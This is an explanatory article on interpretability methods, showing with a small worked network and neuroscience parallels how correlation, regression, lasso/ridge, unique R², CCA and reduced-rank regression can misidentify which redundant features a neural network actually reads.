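# Measuring which redundant features a neural network relies on with regression, canonical correlation and group Shapley values

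## Why can a feature's correlation with the output mislead about what a network uses?

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing intermediate variables, with thousands in each layer of a large language model. Researchers who want to predict or change a network's behaviour need to know which of these variables the output depends on. The simplest approach is to correlate each variable with the output over many inputs. This works well when the variables vary independently, but in trained networks they mostly do not. The same information appears in many variables and later computation uses only some of them, so a variable that does not affect the output can correlate with it about as strongly as one that does. Other methods analyse the variables together: regression on whole sets of them, canonical correlation analysis (which finds the combinations of activations and of outputs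 that correlate most) and Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a group).

### Activations, features and use

An activation is the number that a unit of the network takes on a given input. Single units, or neurons, often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have therefore turned to other units of analysis, mainly directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An SAE latent is the strength of one of these directions on a given input.

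Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if it has causal relevance to the concept it stands for. Using that definition would settle in advance which features a network uses, so a study of reliance needs a weaker one. Here, a feature is any single measured internal variable, whether a neuron, a direction or an SAE latent. Features are redundant when they carry overlapping information and so correlate with one another. SAEs add more redundancy because several latents in one dictionary can encode nearly the same concept, and these latents tend to be active together.

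A network relies on a feature, or uses it, if changing that feature while holding the others fixed changes the output. The same definition applies to a group of features. Reliance is distributed when the network relies on a group but no single feature in it accounts for much of the effect.

A variable is decodable if a probe, a predictor (usually linear) fitted to the activations, can recover it. This is a weaker property than being used by the network. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step accesses, and a probe will find those too. In *How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for brains. The retina already carries information about how probable different states of the world are, because one could compute it from retinal activity with Bayes' rule,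 but they count it as a representation only if the brain goes on to use it.

"Decoding" can mean different things in neuroscience and machine learning. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, use "encoding" for the relation between neural responses and the stimulus, and "decoding" for the relation between neural responses and behaviour. In this sense, the brain uses the neurons it "decodes", whereas "decodable" in machine learning means only that an outside observer could extract the information.

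The per-feature output correlation is the correlation of one feature with the output, ignoring all the others. It takes little compute, which matters when there are hundreds of thousands of features to rank, and researchers rely on it today. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) correlate each SAE latent with whether a language model got a task right, using about 16,000 latents in each of the 26 layers of Google's Gemma-2 2B. They then take the top latent from each layer and add its direction to the model's activations as it runs, to try to improve its answers.

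They do not trust the ranking alone, because a latent can co-occur with success without driving it. One version of their method keeps a latent only if adding it improves results on validation data. With Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, 27 of 31 latents passed that check on a benchmark of harmful requests, but only 5 of 31 passed on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. These results suggest that a high correlation means rather different things on different tasks, though the check is not quite a test of reliance, since a model may well use a latent and still gain nothing from having more of it. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), researchers working with SAEs generally discover features by how they covary with behaviour, and then use them by intervening on them.

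### What the correlation is made of

Suppose later computation in the network forms the output as a weighted sum of n features, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, or y = w·x for short. The numbers w₁ to wₙ are the readout weights. Raising xₖ by one unit while the other features stay fixed changes y by wₖ, so the network relies on feature k exactly when wₖ is not zero.

The correlation also depends on covariance, which is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means. Let Σ be the table (matrix) of covariances between all pairs of features, with each feature's own variance on the diagonal. Because y is a sum, its covariance with xₖ is a sum as well:

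Cov(xₖ, y) = w₁Σₖ₁ + w₂Σₖ₂ + … + wₙΣₖₙ = (Σw)ₖ

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

corr(xₖ, y) = (Σw)ₖ / (sd(xₖ) · sd(y)), with sd(y)² = w·Σw

Only one term in the sum, wₖΣₖₖ, depends on the feature's own weight. Each of the others is the feature's covariance with another feature, multiplied by that other feature's weight. If no two features correlate, these other terms are zero and the correlation reduces to wₖ · sd(xₖ) / sd(y), the readout weight scaled by how much the feature varies relative to the output. Otherwise, the correlation combines both contributions, and we can't tell from it alone how large each one is.

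### A network with a known readout

Four features are enough to show how far this can go. In the example network, a signal z has variance 1. Features x₁, x₂ and x₃ each equal z plus private noise of variance 0.25, independent from one feature to the next, so each has variance 1.25 and any two of them correlate at 0.8. Feature x₄ is independent of the other three and has variance 1. The output is

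y = x₁ + x₂ + x₄

and the network never reads x₃. The variance of y is 5.5.

| Feature | Readout weight | Own part of covariance | Borrowed part | Covariance with y | Correlation with y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.86 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.86 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| x₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |

The score of x₃ comes entirely from x₁ and x₂, half from each. The score of x₄ is little more than half as large, although x₄ has the same weight in the network as x₁ and x₂. Selecting the three features most correlated with the output would therefore drop x₄ and keep x₃, which has no effect on the output.

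Fitting a straight line to y against a single feature produces the same error in units of the output. For x₃ the slope is 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the line predicts that raising x₃ by one unit will raise the output by 1.6, but the change has no effect. For x₁ the line predicts 1.8 and the true effect is 1. The slope is correct only for x₄, which is uncorrelated with the other features. The squared correlations also don't add up to a meaningful total. Each is the share of the output's variance that one feature predicts (its R²), and the four shares here are 0.74, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.18, which sum to more than twice the output's variance.

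Guo and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which two features are exact copies of one variable and the output equals the second feature. A probe on the first feature then implies that increasing it by one unit will change the output by one unit, but the change actually has no effect on the output.

A feature that the network does not read can even correlate with the output more strongly than the features it does read. For example, a network might read three noisy copies of z and a feature x₄, but not a fifth feature that equals z exactly. The noisy copies each correlate with the output at 0.89, and the fifth feature correlates at 0.91. Summing the copies averages away much of their noise, so the sum correlates more strongly with z than with any one copy.

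A network can also use a feature that is uncorrelated with its output. Suppose features a and b each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and the output is a − 0.8b. The covariance of b with the output is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so their correlation is also 0, even though b has a weight of −0.8.

### Choice correlations in neuroscience

Neuroscientists encountered this problem first, with neurons as the features and an animal's decision as the output. Parker (2013), in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, recounts experiments in which monkeys judged the direction of a field of moving dots. Some of the visual cortex neurons that fire most for leftward motion, for example, fired more on trials where the monkey chose "left", even when the stimulus was the same. The usual measure is choice probability, which is how often an observer could guess the animal's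 choice from that neuron's activity alone. Chance is 0.5. Parker gives 0.55 as a typical average and cites studies with values from 0.67 to 0.75.

Such values are implausibly high if each one reflects only that neuron's own contribution. By Parker's rough calculation, three independent neurons with scores like the highest ones would together predict the decision more than 95% of the time. The experimenter's electrode would then have had to land on one of those three among the 100,000 or more neurons in a small column of cortex. But neurons' activity fluctuates together, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 between pairs recorded during the motion task. Parker concludes that the size of a neuron's decision-related signal depends mainly on how strongly the neuron correlates with the rest of the pool, and is not a reliable basis for judging its own contribution.

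Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived the mathematical relation. Their setting was the standard model of a simple decision, in which a weighted sum of neural responses either passes a threshold or does not. Haefner (2018), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, restates the result. For an animal that makes both choices equally often, it comes to approximately

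choice probability of neuron k ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) · (Σw)ₖ / (sd(xₖ) · sd(y))

where y is now the weighted sum behind the decision. The fraction on the right is the per-feature output correlation again, so choice probability is that correlation on a different scale, and the typical 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11.

In *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) study choice correlation, the correlation between a neuron's activity and an animal's choice. They note that a neuron the brain does not read can still have a choice correlation if it is correlated with a neuron the brain does read. In hindsight, they find it unsurprising that choice correlations sometimes conflict with the effects of inactivating a brain area.

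In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) simulated what amounts to a larger version of x₃. They split 1,000 model neurons, tuned to the direction of the animal's own movement, into two pools of 500. The decision rule gave the first pool a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. Neurons in the second pool still had significant choice probabilities, provided that their noise correlated with that of the first pool. These choice probabilities were larger when noise correlation rose more steeply with similarity of tuning. When the researchers removed the correlations between the pools, the second pool's choice probabilities departed from chance only if the decision rule gave that pool some weight. One neuron's choice probability isn't enough to tell which of the two situations holds.

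Anyone who knows Σ can in principle use the formula to solve for w, as a joint regression does. This is difficult in brains because measuring Σ requires simultaneous recordings from a great many neurons, but in an artificial network every activation can be recorded.

### Networks without noise

The two fields also differ in what varies. A choice correlation uses the trial-to-trial noise that remains when the stimulus is fixed. Yang and colleagues separate this noise into an internal part, which remains even when every aspect of the stimulus is fixed, and an external part, which comes from irrelevant aspects of the stimulus such as lighting or position. An artificial network usually has no internal noise, so the same input produces the same activations each time. Every covariance at a fixed input is therefore zero, and the correlation is undefined.

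So the variation has to come from the inputs, and Σ reflects the researcher's choice of inputs as much as it reflects the network. Any feature that tracks a property of the input will tend to covary with an output that tracks the same property. If the example network is deterministic, its "private noise" is variation in the input that affects only one feature.

The choice of inputs can reverse a ranking of features by their correlation with the output. If we keep only inputs with the same value of z, the variance of the output y falls from 5.5 to 1.5. The correlation of x₄ with y rises from 0.43 to 0.82, while those of x₁ and x₂ drop from 0.86 to 0.41 and that of x₃ drops to 0. The readout weights don't change. The new ranking correctly puts x₃ last, but it puts x₁ and x₂ well below x₄ because they vary little when z is fixed.

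Guo and colleagues take a similar precaution with language models. Before computing any estimate, they sort the prompts into strata that share a task, an answer and a length in tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Without this sorting, a probe would largely pick up differences in answer and length. In the median case, differences between strata made up most of the pooled probe coefficient. But sorting removes only the variation that comes from the properties it holds constant. Two duplicate SAE latents share variation that the prompt's answer and length don't explain, so they will usually stay correlated within a stratum, much as neurons with shared noise do under a fixed stimulus.

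## Does predicting the output from all features at once recover what the network reads?

A feature's covariance with the output includes contributions from the other features it correlates with. Regressing the output on all the features together can remove these contributions, because the regression accounts for how the features covary. Under some conditions, it recovers the readout weights exactly.

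### The least-squares solution

Least-squares regression finds the weights b for which the prediction b·x has the smallest average squared error. If we measure every variable from its mean and write c for the list of covariances Cov(xₖ, y), the error is

E[(y − b·x)²] = Var(y) − 2b·c + b·Σb

Setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives Σb = c. If Σ has an inverse, there is exactly one solution:

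b = Σ⁻¹c

In practice, researchers use sample covariances instead of the true ones. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* (Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula as the covariance of each feature with the output, normalised by the features' covariances with each other. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) derives the same formula for predicting one brain area's activity from another's.

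The formula gives the best linear prediction of any output, however the network produces it. If the readout is linear and the regression includes every feature it reads, then c = Σw, so b = Σ⁻¹Σw = w.

In the example network, c is (2.25, 2.25, 2, 1). For the three correlated features, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to subtracting 2 from each covariance and multiplying the result by 4, which gives 1, 1 and 0. Feature x₄ is uncorrelated with the others and keeps its slope of 1. The regression therefore returns (1, 1, 0, 1), which is the true readout.

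The weight on a feature equals the slope of y against the part of that feature that the other features cannot predict. The part of x₃ that x₁, x₂ and x₄ cannot predict is uncorrelated with all three of them. It is therefore uncorrelated with y, which is their sum, so x₃ gets a weight of zero. For x₁, the unpredictable part has a variance of only 0.36 out of 1.25, so the regression estimates the weight from less than a third of the feature's variation. When the output has no noise, this smaller variation doesn't matter, and five inputs are normally enough to determine four weights and a constant exactly.

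### Features missing from the regression

Suppose the researcher did not record x₁. The best weights on x₂, x₃ and x₄ are now 1.44, 0.44 and 1. The best prediction of x₁ from the other features is 0.44x₂ + 0.44x₃, so each of these two features takes on 0.44 of the missing feature's weight. In general, if S is the set of recorded features and U the set of unrecorded ones,

b_S = w_S + Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SU w_U

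where the subscripts pick out the matching blocks of Σ and parts of w. The second term is zero only if the unrecorded features have no weight in the readout, if they don't correlate with the recorded ones, or if their contributions happen to cancel.

Without x₁, the regression gives substantial weight to a feature that the network never reads. The quality of the fit does little to reveal this error, because the regression still predicts 93% of the output's variance and would do so on new inputs too.

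*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) describes how an unrecorded variable that affects both a feature and a response can make the feature useful for predicting the response, even when the feature has no effect on that response. Here z is such a variable because it affects x₃ directly and affects the output through the missing x₁.

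Regressions on a language model usually leave out some of the model's inputs to later computation. SAE latents do not reproduce a layer's activations perfectly, and later layers also read the remainder. Later computation may also use activations at other tokens in the prompt. Some analyses deliberately limit the feature set. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ran one set of regressions on at most 1,000 SAE latents per setting, favouring those active on the most prompts. The full dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

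### Noise and penalties

The readout of an artificial network adds no noise of its own, but a regression target often behaves as if it were noisy. The network may sample its answer at random, the target may be a yes-or-no grade, or the output may depend on features in ways that a weighted sum cannot capture. If we treat all of this as independent noise with variance σ², the sampling variance of a weight estimated from n inputs is approximately

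Var(bₖ) ≈ σ² / (n · Var(xₖ)) · 1/(1 − Rₖ²)

where Rₖ² is the share of feature k's variance that the other features predict. For x₁ this share is 0.71 and the last factor is 3.5. Estimating the weight on x₁ as precisely as if it were uncorrelated with the others therefore takes 3.5 times as many inputs. If the private noise of the three correlated features had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the factor would be about 67. With exact duplicates Σ has no inverse, and many different sets of weights predict equally well.

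Redundancy harms the estimate of a group's total weight much less than the estimates of the individual weights. The weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ sum to 2, and the estimate of this sum has a third of the sampling variance of the estimate of any one of them. So a researcher may know the total weight of a group of redundant features quite well and still be unable to tell which features account for it.

Holdgraf and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of at least ten times as many data points as features. Language models have so many neurons that researchers rarely come close to this ratio. When there are fewer data points than features, least squares has no unique solution. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights to the average squared error. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the solution becomes (Σ + λI)⁻¹c,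 where I is the identity matrix. The lasso adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

Even with unlimited data, the penalties change the answer on the example network:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Ridge, λ = 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
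| Lasso, λ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lasso, λ = 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge spreads weight across correlated features, including x₃. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances in c, so the ranking of features approaches their ranking by covariance. At λ = 4, ridge ranks x₃ above x₄.

The lasso correctly leaves x₃ at zero here, though a strong penalty removes x₄, which the network does read. The lasso can also select a feature the network doesn't read. In the earlier network with an unread fifth feature that equals z exactly, if we first scale all the features to equal variance, as is common, the lasso gives the fifth feature some weight at every penalty too weak to set every weight to zero. Over a range of strong penalties, it selects only the fifth feature. With enough data, ordinary least squares would give that feature zero weight.

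*H-Neurons* (2025) used a lasso-penalised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict from every neuron's contribution whether a language model's response was a hallucination. It treated the learned weights as a direct measure of each neuron's role. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 neurons. It started from 2,000 questions in each of three datasets, sampled ten answers per question, and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

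The lasso selected between two and nine neurons in each case. Cavus and colleagues scored the predictions on held-out questions by AUROC, the probability that the regression ranks a random hallucinated response above a random correct one (chance is 0.5). For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. For MedGemma, it was 0.96, 0.74 and 0.61.

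They then checked whether the selection was unique. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron the lasso had left out. When they refitted the regression on resampled data, two selections shared on average 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. At most a quarter of the lasso's choices also ranked at the top under a ridge penalty. The ridge comparison can't show which ranking is closer to the readout, because ridge weights drift toward each neuron's separate covariance with the output. Together, the checks show that a handful of neurons can predict the output accurately even when many other handfuls would do about as well.

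### Nonlinear readouts

When the readout is not a weighted sum, Σ⁻¹c still gives its best linear approximation over the inputs the researcher used. If the features are jointly normal, each weight equals the average slope of the output with respect to that feature (Stein's lemma). A feature the network does not read then still gets a weight of zero, but a feature it does read may also get zero. For example, if the output is the product x₁x₄, raising x₁ increases the output when x₄ is positive and decreases it when x₄ is negative. The average slope is zero for both features, so the regression predicts none of the output's variation.

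SAE latents are zero on most inputs and positive on the rest, so they are far from normally distributed. Without normality, the regression can give weight to features the network does not read. For example, suppose a feature a follows a standard normal distribution and the network outputs a². A second feature b, which the network does not read, equals a² plus independent noise of variance 0.5. The regression gives a weight of 0 to a and 0.8 to b, so it explains 80% of the output's variance using only the unread feature.

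Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how far language models depart from additivity by keeping or removing random subsets of SAE latents and measuring the effect on behaviour. Their analysis assumes that each latent's inclusion is chosen independently, so redundancy between latents cannot distort it in the way described above, and a sum of single-latent effects misses only the interactions between latents. In 18 combinations of model and behaviour, such sums fitted better for SAE latents than for randomly rotated directions in the same space. But adding terms for pairs of latents improved the ranking of held-out subsets in all 18. On one task, steering a model on MMLU-Pro, ranking accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78. A linear regression on SAE latents is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but it leaves out interactions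 large enough to change its rankings.

### Joint and unique R²

A researcher can measure how well a whole set of features predicts the output, instead of interpreting individual weights. The set's joint R² is the share of the output's variance that it predicts by itself. Its unique R² is how much the full regression's R² falls when the researcher drops the set and refits on the remaining features.

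| Set | Joint R² | R² lost when dropped |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| x₃ | 0.58 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The columns differ because the features are redundant. Refitting lets x₂ and x₃ substitute for x₁, so the loss from dropping x₁ is only 0.07, less than half the loss for x₄, even though the network gives x₁ and x₄ the same weight. For a single feature, the loss equals the squared weight times the variance that the other features cannot predict, divided by the variance of y. If every feature is recorded and the readout is linear, the loss is zero only when the weight is zero, so it is a sound test of whether the network reads a feature but a poor measure of how much the network relies on it.

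The loss from dropping a group of features measures how much of the prediction the remaining features cannot replace, but it does not show which members of the group the network reads. Dropping x₁ and x₂, the only correlated features the network reads, gives a loss of 0.24 because x₃ can replace most of what they supplied. Dropping x₃ as well raises the loss to 0.82, even though the network does not read x₃, because x₃ is no longer available as a substitute.

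The losses for the four single features sum to 0.31, while the full regression has an R² of 1. The remaining 0.69 is variance that the regression can predict in more than one way, and the method doesn't assign it to any feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) used this subtraction to divide up how well a language model's SAE latents predict brain activity in people following stories. About 22% of the variance was shared between sets of latents. Roughly 6,700 latents related to meaning were so redundant that they varied along the equivalent of about 1,200 independent dimensions. The study chose the ridge penalty separately for each set and scored predictions on stories left out of the fitting. Both precautions matter, since a penalty tuned for one set may worsen another's predictions, and adding any feature improves the fit to the training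 data.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) shows how quickly a joint fit can saturate. OpenAI's GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. A logistic regression predicted the model's failures with an AUROC of 0.84 from the top-ranked SAE latent alone, and did no better with the top ten. It reached 0.92 with fifty latents, and 0.93 with either all 24,576 latents or the layer's 768 raw activations. The equal scores for the full set of latents and the raw activations mean that both carry about the same linearly usable information about failure, but they give no reason to think that the model reads one set of variables rather than the other.

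### What the regression should predict

The results so far assume that the target is the network's own output. Many probes instead predict the true label, the property of the input that the network should output. If z is the label in the example network, regressing it on the four features gives weights of 0.31, 0.31, 0.31 and 0, with an R² of 0.92. These weights are right for decoding z, because x₃ carries as much information about z as x₁ and x₂ do, and x₄ carries none. But they are wrong about how the readout uses both x₃ and x₄.

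Predicting the output from the features measures how they covary with behaviour. This comes closer to measuring what the network uses, but the result depends on which form of the output is predicted. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example. A network's final state holds a label Z that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network scores two possible answers as 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always lower, so the network always gives the first answer. A regression predicting the chosen answer therefore has no variation to explain, although one predicting the second score would show that it depends completely on the state. The second score still contains all the information about Z, even though a probe for Z would be right every time the network is wrong, which might suggest that the information was lost on the way to the output.

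When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, it may mention an answer well before giving it as final, so a probe that predicts the final answer may only be detecting an upcoming mention. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends fitting two probes at each position, one for the final answer and one for the answer the model is about to mention. Success at predicting the final answer is evidence of a decision only if the upcoming mention does not explain it. The study found a strong final-answer signal in one setting with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but even such a signal does not show when the model settled on its answer. The study also warns that a probe's failure to train does not show whether the information is present.

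A third option is to predict the output while holding the label fixed, as choice correlations do in neuroscience when the stimulus stays the same. In the example network, x₁, x₂ and x₃ correlate only because they all depend on the label z, so with z fixed, x₃ can no longer substitute for x₁. The regression still returns (1, 1, 0, 1), and now it gives x₃ a weight of zero even if x₁ is missing.

A real label seldom captures all of the shared drive. Suppose the label accounts for half of the variance of z, and the rest comes from something else that the three features track, such as the topic of the prompt. With x₁ unrecorded, fixing the label lowers the weight on x₃ from 0.44 to 0.40, so removing half of the shared variance removes only a tenth of the error.

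Studies of language models often predict whether the answer is correct, which depends on both the output and the label. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did this for two sizes of Gemma 3 on eight multiple-choice datasets. They took SAE latents from six kinds of position in the text, such as the question, the answer options and the final token of the prompt. They used lasso-penalised logistic regression to predict whether the answer was correct. They used ridge regression to predict the entropy of the model's answer (how evenly it spread probability over the options) and the margin (the correct option's score minus the highest score among the wrong options). They used roughly 60% of the questions for fitting, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and weighted each regression's evidence by how well it did on the validation questions. They found predictive signals about error and uncertainty in both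 models and all the datasets.

The margin is a finer measure than a right-or-wrong grade, but a latent that pushes the model toward option A raises the margin when A is correct and lowers it when another option is correct. These effects can cancel over a balanced set of questions, so the regression may miss a latent that the model relies on heavily. A latent that tracks the format of the question can also predict errors, because some formats are harder. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore varied the prompt template and the order of the options, and screened out latents that responded strongly to these changes. When they adapted an earlier method for finding hallucination-related latents, 95.5% of the latents it gave nonzero weight failed the screen.

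### Weights and patterns

A well-known argument in neuroimaging seems to imply that regression weights should not be interpreted at all. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. The first contains a signal of interest s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only d. The best decoder of s subtracts the second channel from the first, so both channels get weights of equal size, even though the second contains none of s.

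Their remedy is to convert the decoder's weights into what they call an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each channel expresses the decoded signal. For a single decoded signal ŝ = w·x, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(ŝ) = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

They tested it on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. The patterns correlated with the true distribution of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99. The raw weights correlated with it at only 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a lasso penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The patterns were also much more stable from one dataset to the next. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, applied the method to models that predict people's self-reported ethnicity or race from connections between brain regions. The resulting maps correlated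 at 0.73 across two separate groups of people.

For the example network, the transformation multiplies (1, 1, 0, 1) by Σ and gives (2.25, 2.25, 2, 1), up to a constant factor. These are the covariances the regression started from. Multiplying by Σ restores the part of each covariance that comes from correlations with other features, which the regression had removed by multiplying by Σ⁻¹. Haufe and colleagues note that for least squares the pattern is the same as the covariance of each channel with the target, and in their simulation these covariances did as well as the transformed weights. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) makes a related criticism, that the pattern depends on the weights only through the model's predictions. Two readouts that use different features but always produce the same output therefore have the same pattern.

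The pattern shows which features express a signal. For this purpose the weight on the distractor channel is a nuisance, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats such "suppressor" variables as a source of false positives. But if a network itself computes the first channel minus the second, changing the second channel changes its output. The network relies on the suppressor, so a pattern that gives it zero is wrong about which features the network uses. The same is true for b in the output a − 0.8b from the previous section.

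Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues show that the best linear weights for judging a small change in a stimulus are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, where f′ lists how much each neuron's average response changes with the stimulus. Multiplying these weights by Σ gives a pattern proportional to f′. The pattern of an optimal readout therefore describes only how the neurons respond to the stimulus, which an experimenter could measure without recording the animal's choices.

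Haufe and colleagues recommend patterns only for some purposes. They distinguish forward models, which describe how underlying causes produce the data, from backward models, which infer those causes from the data, and they hold that only the parameters of forward models are interpretable. They write that when an experimenter controls brain activity to study its effect on behaviour, the model that predicts behaviour is the forward model. A network's activations likewise produce its output, so y = w·x is already a forward model and its weights need no transformation, although regression still recovers them only under certain conditions. Haufe and colleagues also illustrate the need for interpretable models with a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut. But cutting is an intervention, and in the example network a surgeon who relied on the pattern would avoid cutting x₃, even though removing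 it would not affect the output.

Weichwald and colleagues reach a similar position by considering the direction of causation. When brain activity precedes a response, a feature that correlates with the response is only a potential cause of it. If the feature also adds nothing to a prediction from all the recorded features, they conclude that it is not a direct cause, relative to those features. This applies to x₃, which correlates with the output but adds nothing to the full regression. Their rules assume that separate influences never cancel exactly. The output a − 0.8b breaks this assumption, so their rule that a feature uncorrelated with the response cannot be a cause would wrongly rule out b.

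## What do canonical correlation and reduced-rank regression show when there are many outputs?

Most networks have more than one output. An image classifier scores every class, and a language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000. Regressing each output on the features separately would produce a large table of weights in which many columns nearly repeat one another. Reduced-rank regression (RRR) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) replace this table with a few directions in activation space, each paired with a direction in output space. RRR selects the directions that predict the most output variance, while CCA selects those with the highest correlation, even if they explain little of the output variance.

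### The two algorithms

Let C be the table of covariances between features and outputs, with one column per output. The least-squares weights are B = Σ⁻¹C, which is the single-output formula applied to each column. Wu and Pillow give RRR in three steps:

1. Compute B.
2. Find the principal components of the predictions Bᵀx, which are the uncorrelated directions in output space along which the predictions vary most. They are the eigenvectors of BᵀΣB. Put the top r of them into the columns of a matrix V.
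3. Project the weights onto these directions: B_r = BVVᵀ.

The number r is the rank of the weights, and this procedure gives the smallest squared error of any weights with that rank. The errors of the least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the features, so the squared error of any other linear prediction equals the least-squares error plus the squared distance between the two predictions. Limiting the rank affects only this distance, and principal components minimise it.

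CCA treats the two sides symmetrically:

1. Whiten the features, which means transforming them into variables that have variance 1 and do not correlate with one another. Do the same to the outputs.
2. Compute the covariances between the two whitened sets, K = Σ^(−1/2) C Σ_y^(−1/2), where Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the outputs.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of K, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions and gives each pair a strength, its singular value. The singular values of K are the canonical correlations.
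4. Undo the whitening to express each direction as weights on the original features or outputs. These are the canonical weights, and the weighted sums they produce are the canonical variates.

With a single output, CCA adds nothing to regression, because its one canonical correlation is the square root of R² and its weights are proportional to the regression weights.

The two methods also agree when the outputs are white, because Σ_y is then the identity matrix and KᵀK equals BᵀΣB, the matrix that RRR decomposes. With other outputs, RRR gives more weight to directions in which the outputs vary a lot, whereas whitening gives all output directions equal weight.

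### Two outputs in the example network

Suppose the example network has the same four features but two outputs, x₁ + x₂ and 0.1·x₄, so it still doesn't use x₃. Least squares recovers both columns of the readout, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.1). The two outputs have variances 4.5 and 0.01, respectively. They are uncorrelated, so they are also the principal components of the predictions. Rank-1 RRR keeps x₁ + x₂, which accounts for 99.8% of the output variance.

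The rank-1 fit also sets the weight on x₄ to zero, although the network uses x₄. Wu and Pillow use the term "private dimensions" for directions of activity that do not affect the outputs of a low-rank model. x₄ looks private in the rank-1 fit only because the rank is too low, and a rank-2 fit gives it a nonzero weight.

Rank counts a direction with 0.2% of the variance the same as one with 99.8%, so Wu and Pillow suggest also reporting the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ². Each λ is the variance of the predictions along one principal component, and Σ here means a sum. The ratio is 2 if the variance is split equally between two directions. In the example it is 1.004.

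Both canonical correlations equal 1 because each output is an exact weighted sum of the features. CCA therefore can't rank the two directions or identify them uniquely, since after whitening any two perpendicular mixtures of the outputs also have correlations of 1. The pair the software returns depends on rounding error.

RRR does give a ranking, but it depends on the units of the outputs. If the second output were 10·x₄, it would have a variance of 100, and rank-1 RRR would keep x₄ and drop x₁ and x₂. High variance also doesn't always mean that a direction matters for behaviour. Adding the same number to every logit of a language model leaves its token probabilities unchanged, so a direction that moves all the logits together could dominate an RRR fit without affecting any answer. Subtracting the average logit on each input removes this particular problem.

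### Why truncating the weights gives a different answer

Keeping only the largest singular directions of B gives the best low-rank approximation to the weights, but not necessarily to the predictions, because output variance depends on both the size of a weight and how much the activations vary in that direction.

For example, suppose the four features produce two outputs, x₁ − x₂ and x₄. The weights for x₁ − x₂ have length √2 and the weight for x₄ has length 1, so truncation to rank 1 keeps x₁ − x₂. But x₁ and x₂ share the signal z, which cancels in the difference and leaves a variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for x₄. RRR therefore keeps x₄ and predicts two thirds of the total output variance, while the truncated weights predict one third. Wu and Pillow show that the two methods give the same result if the activations vary equally in all directions.

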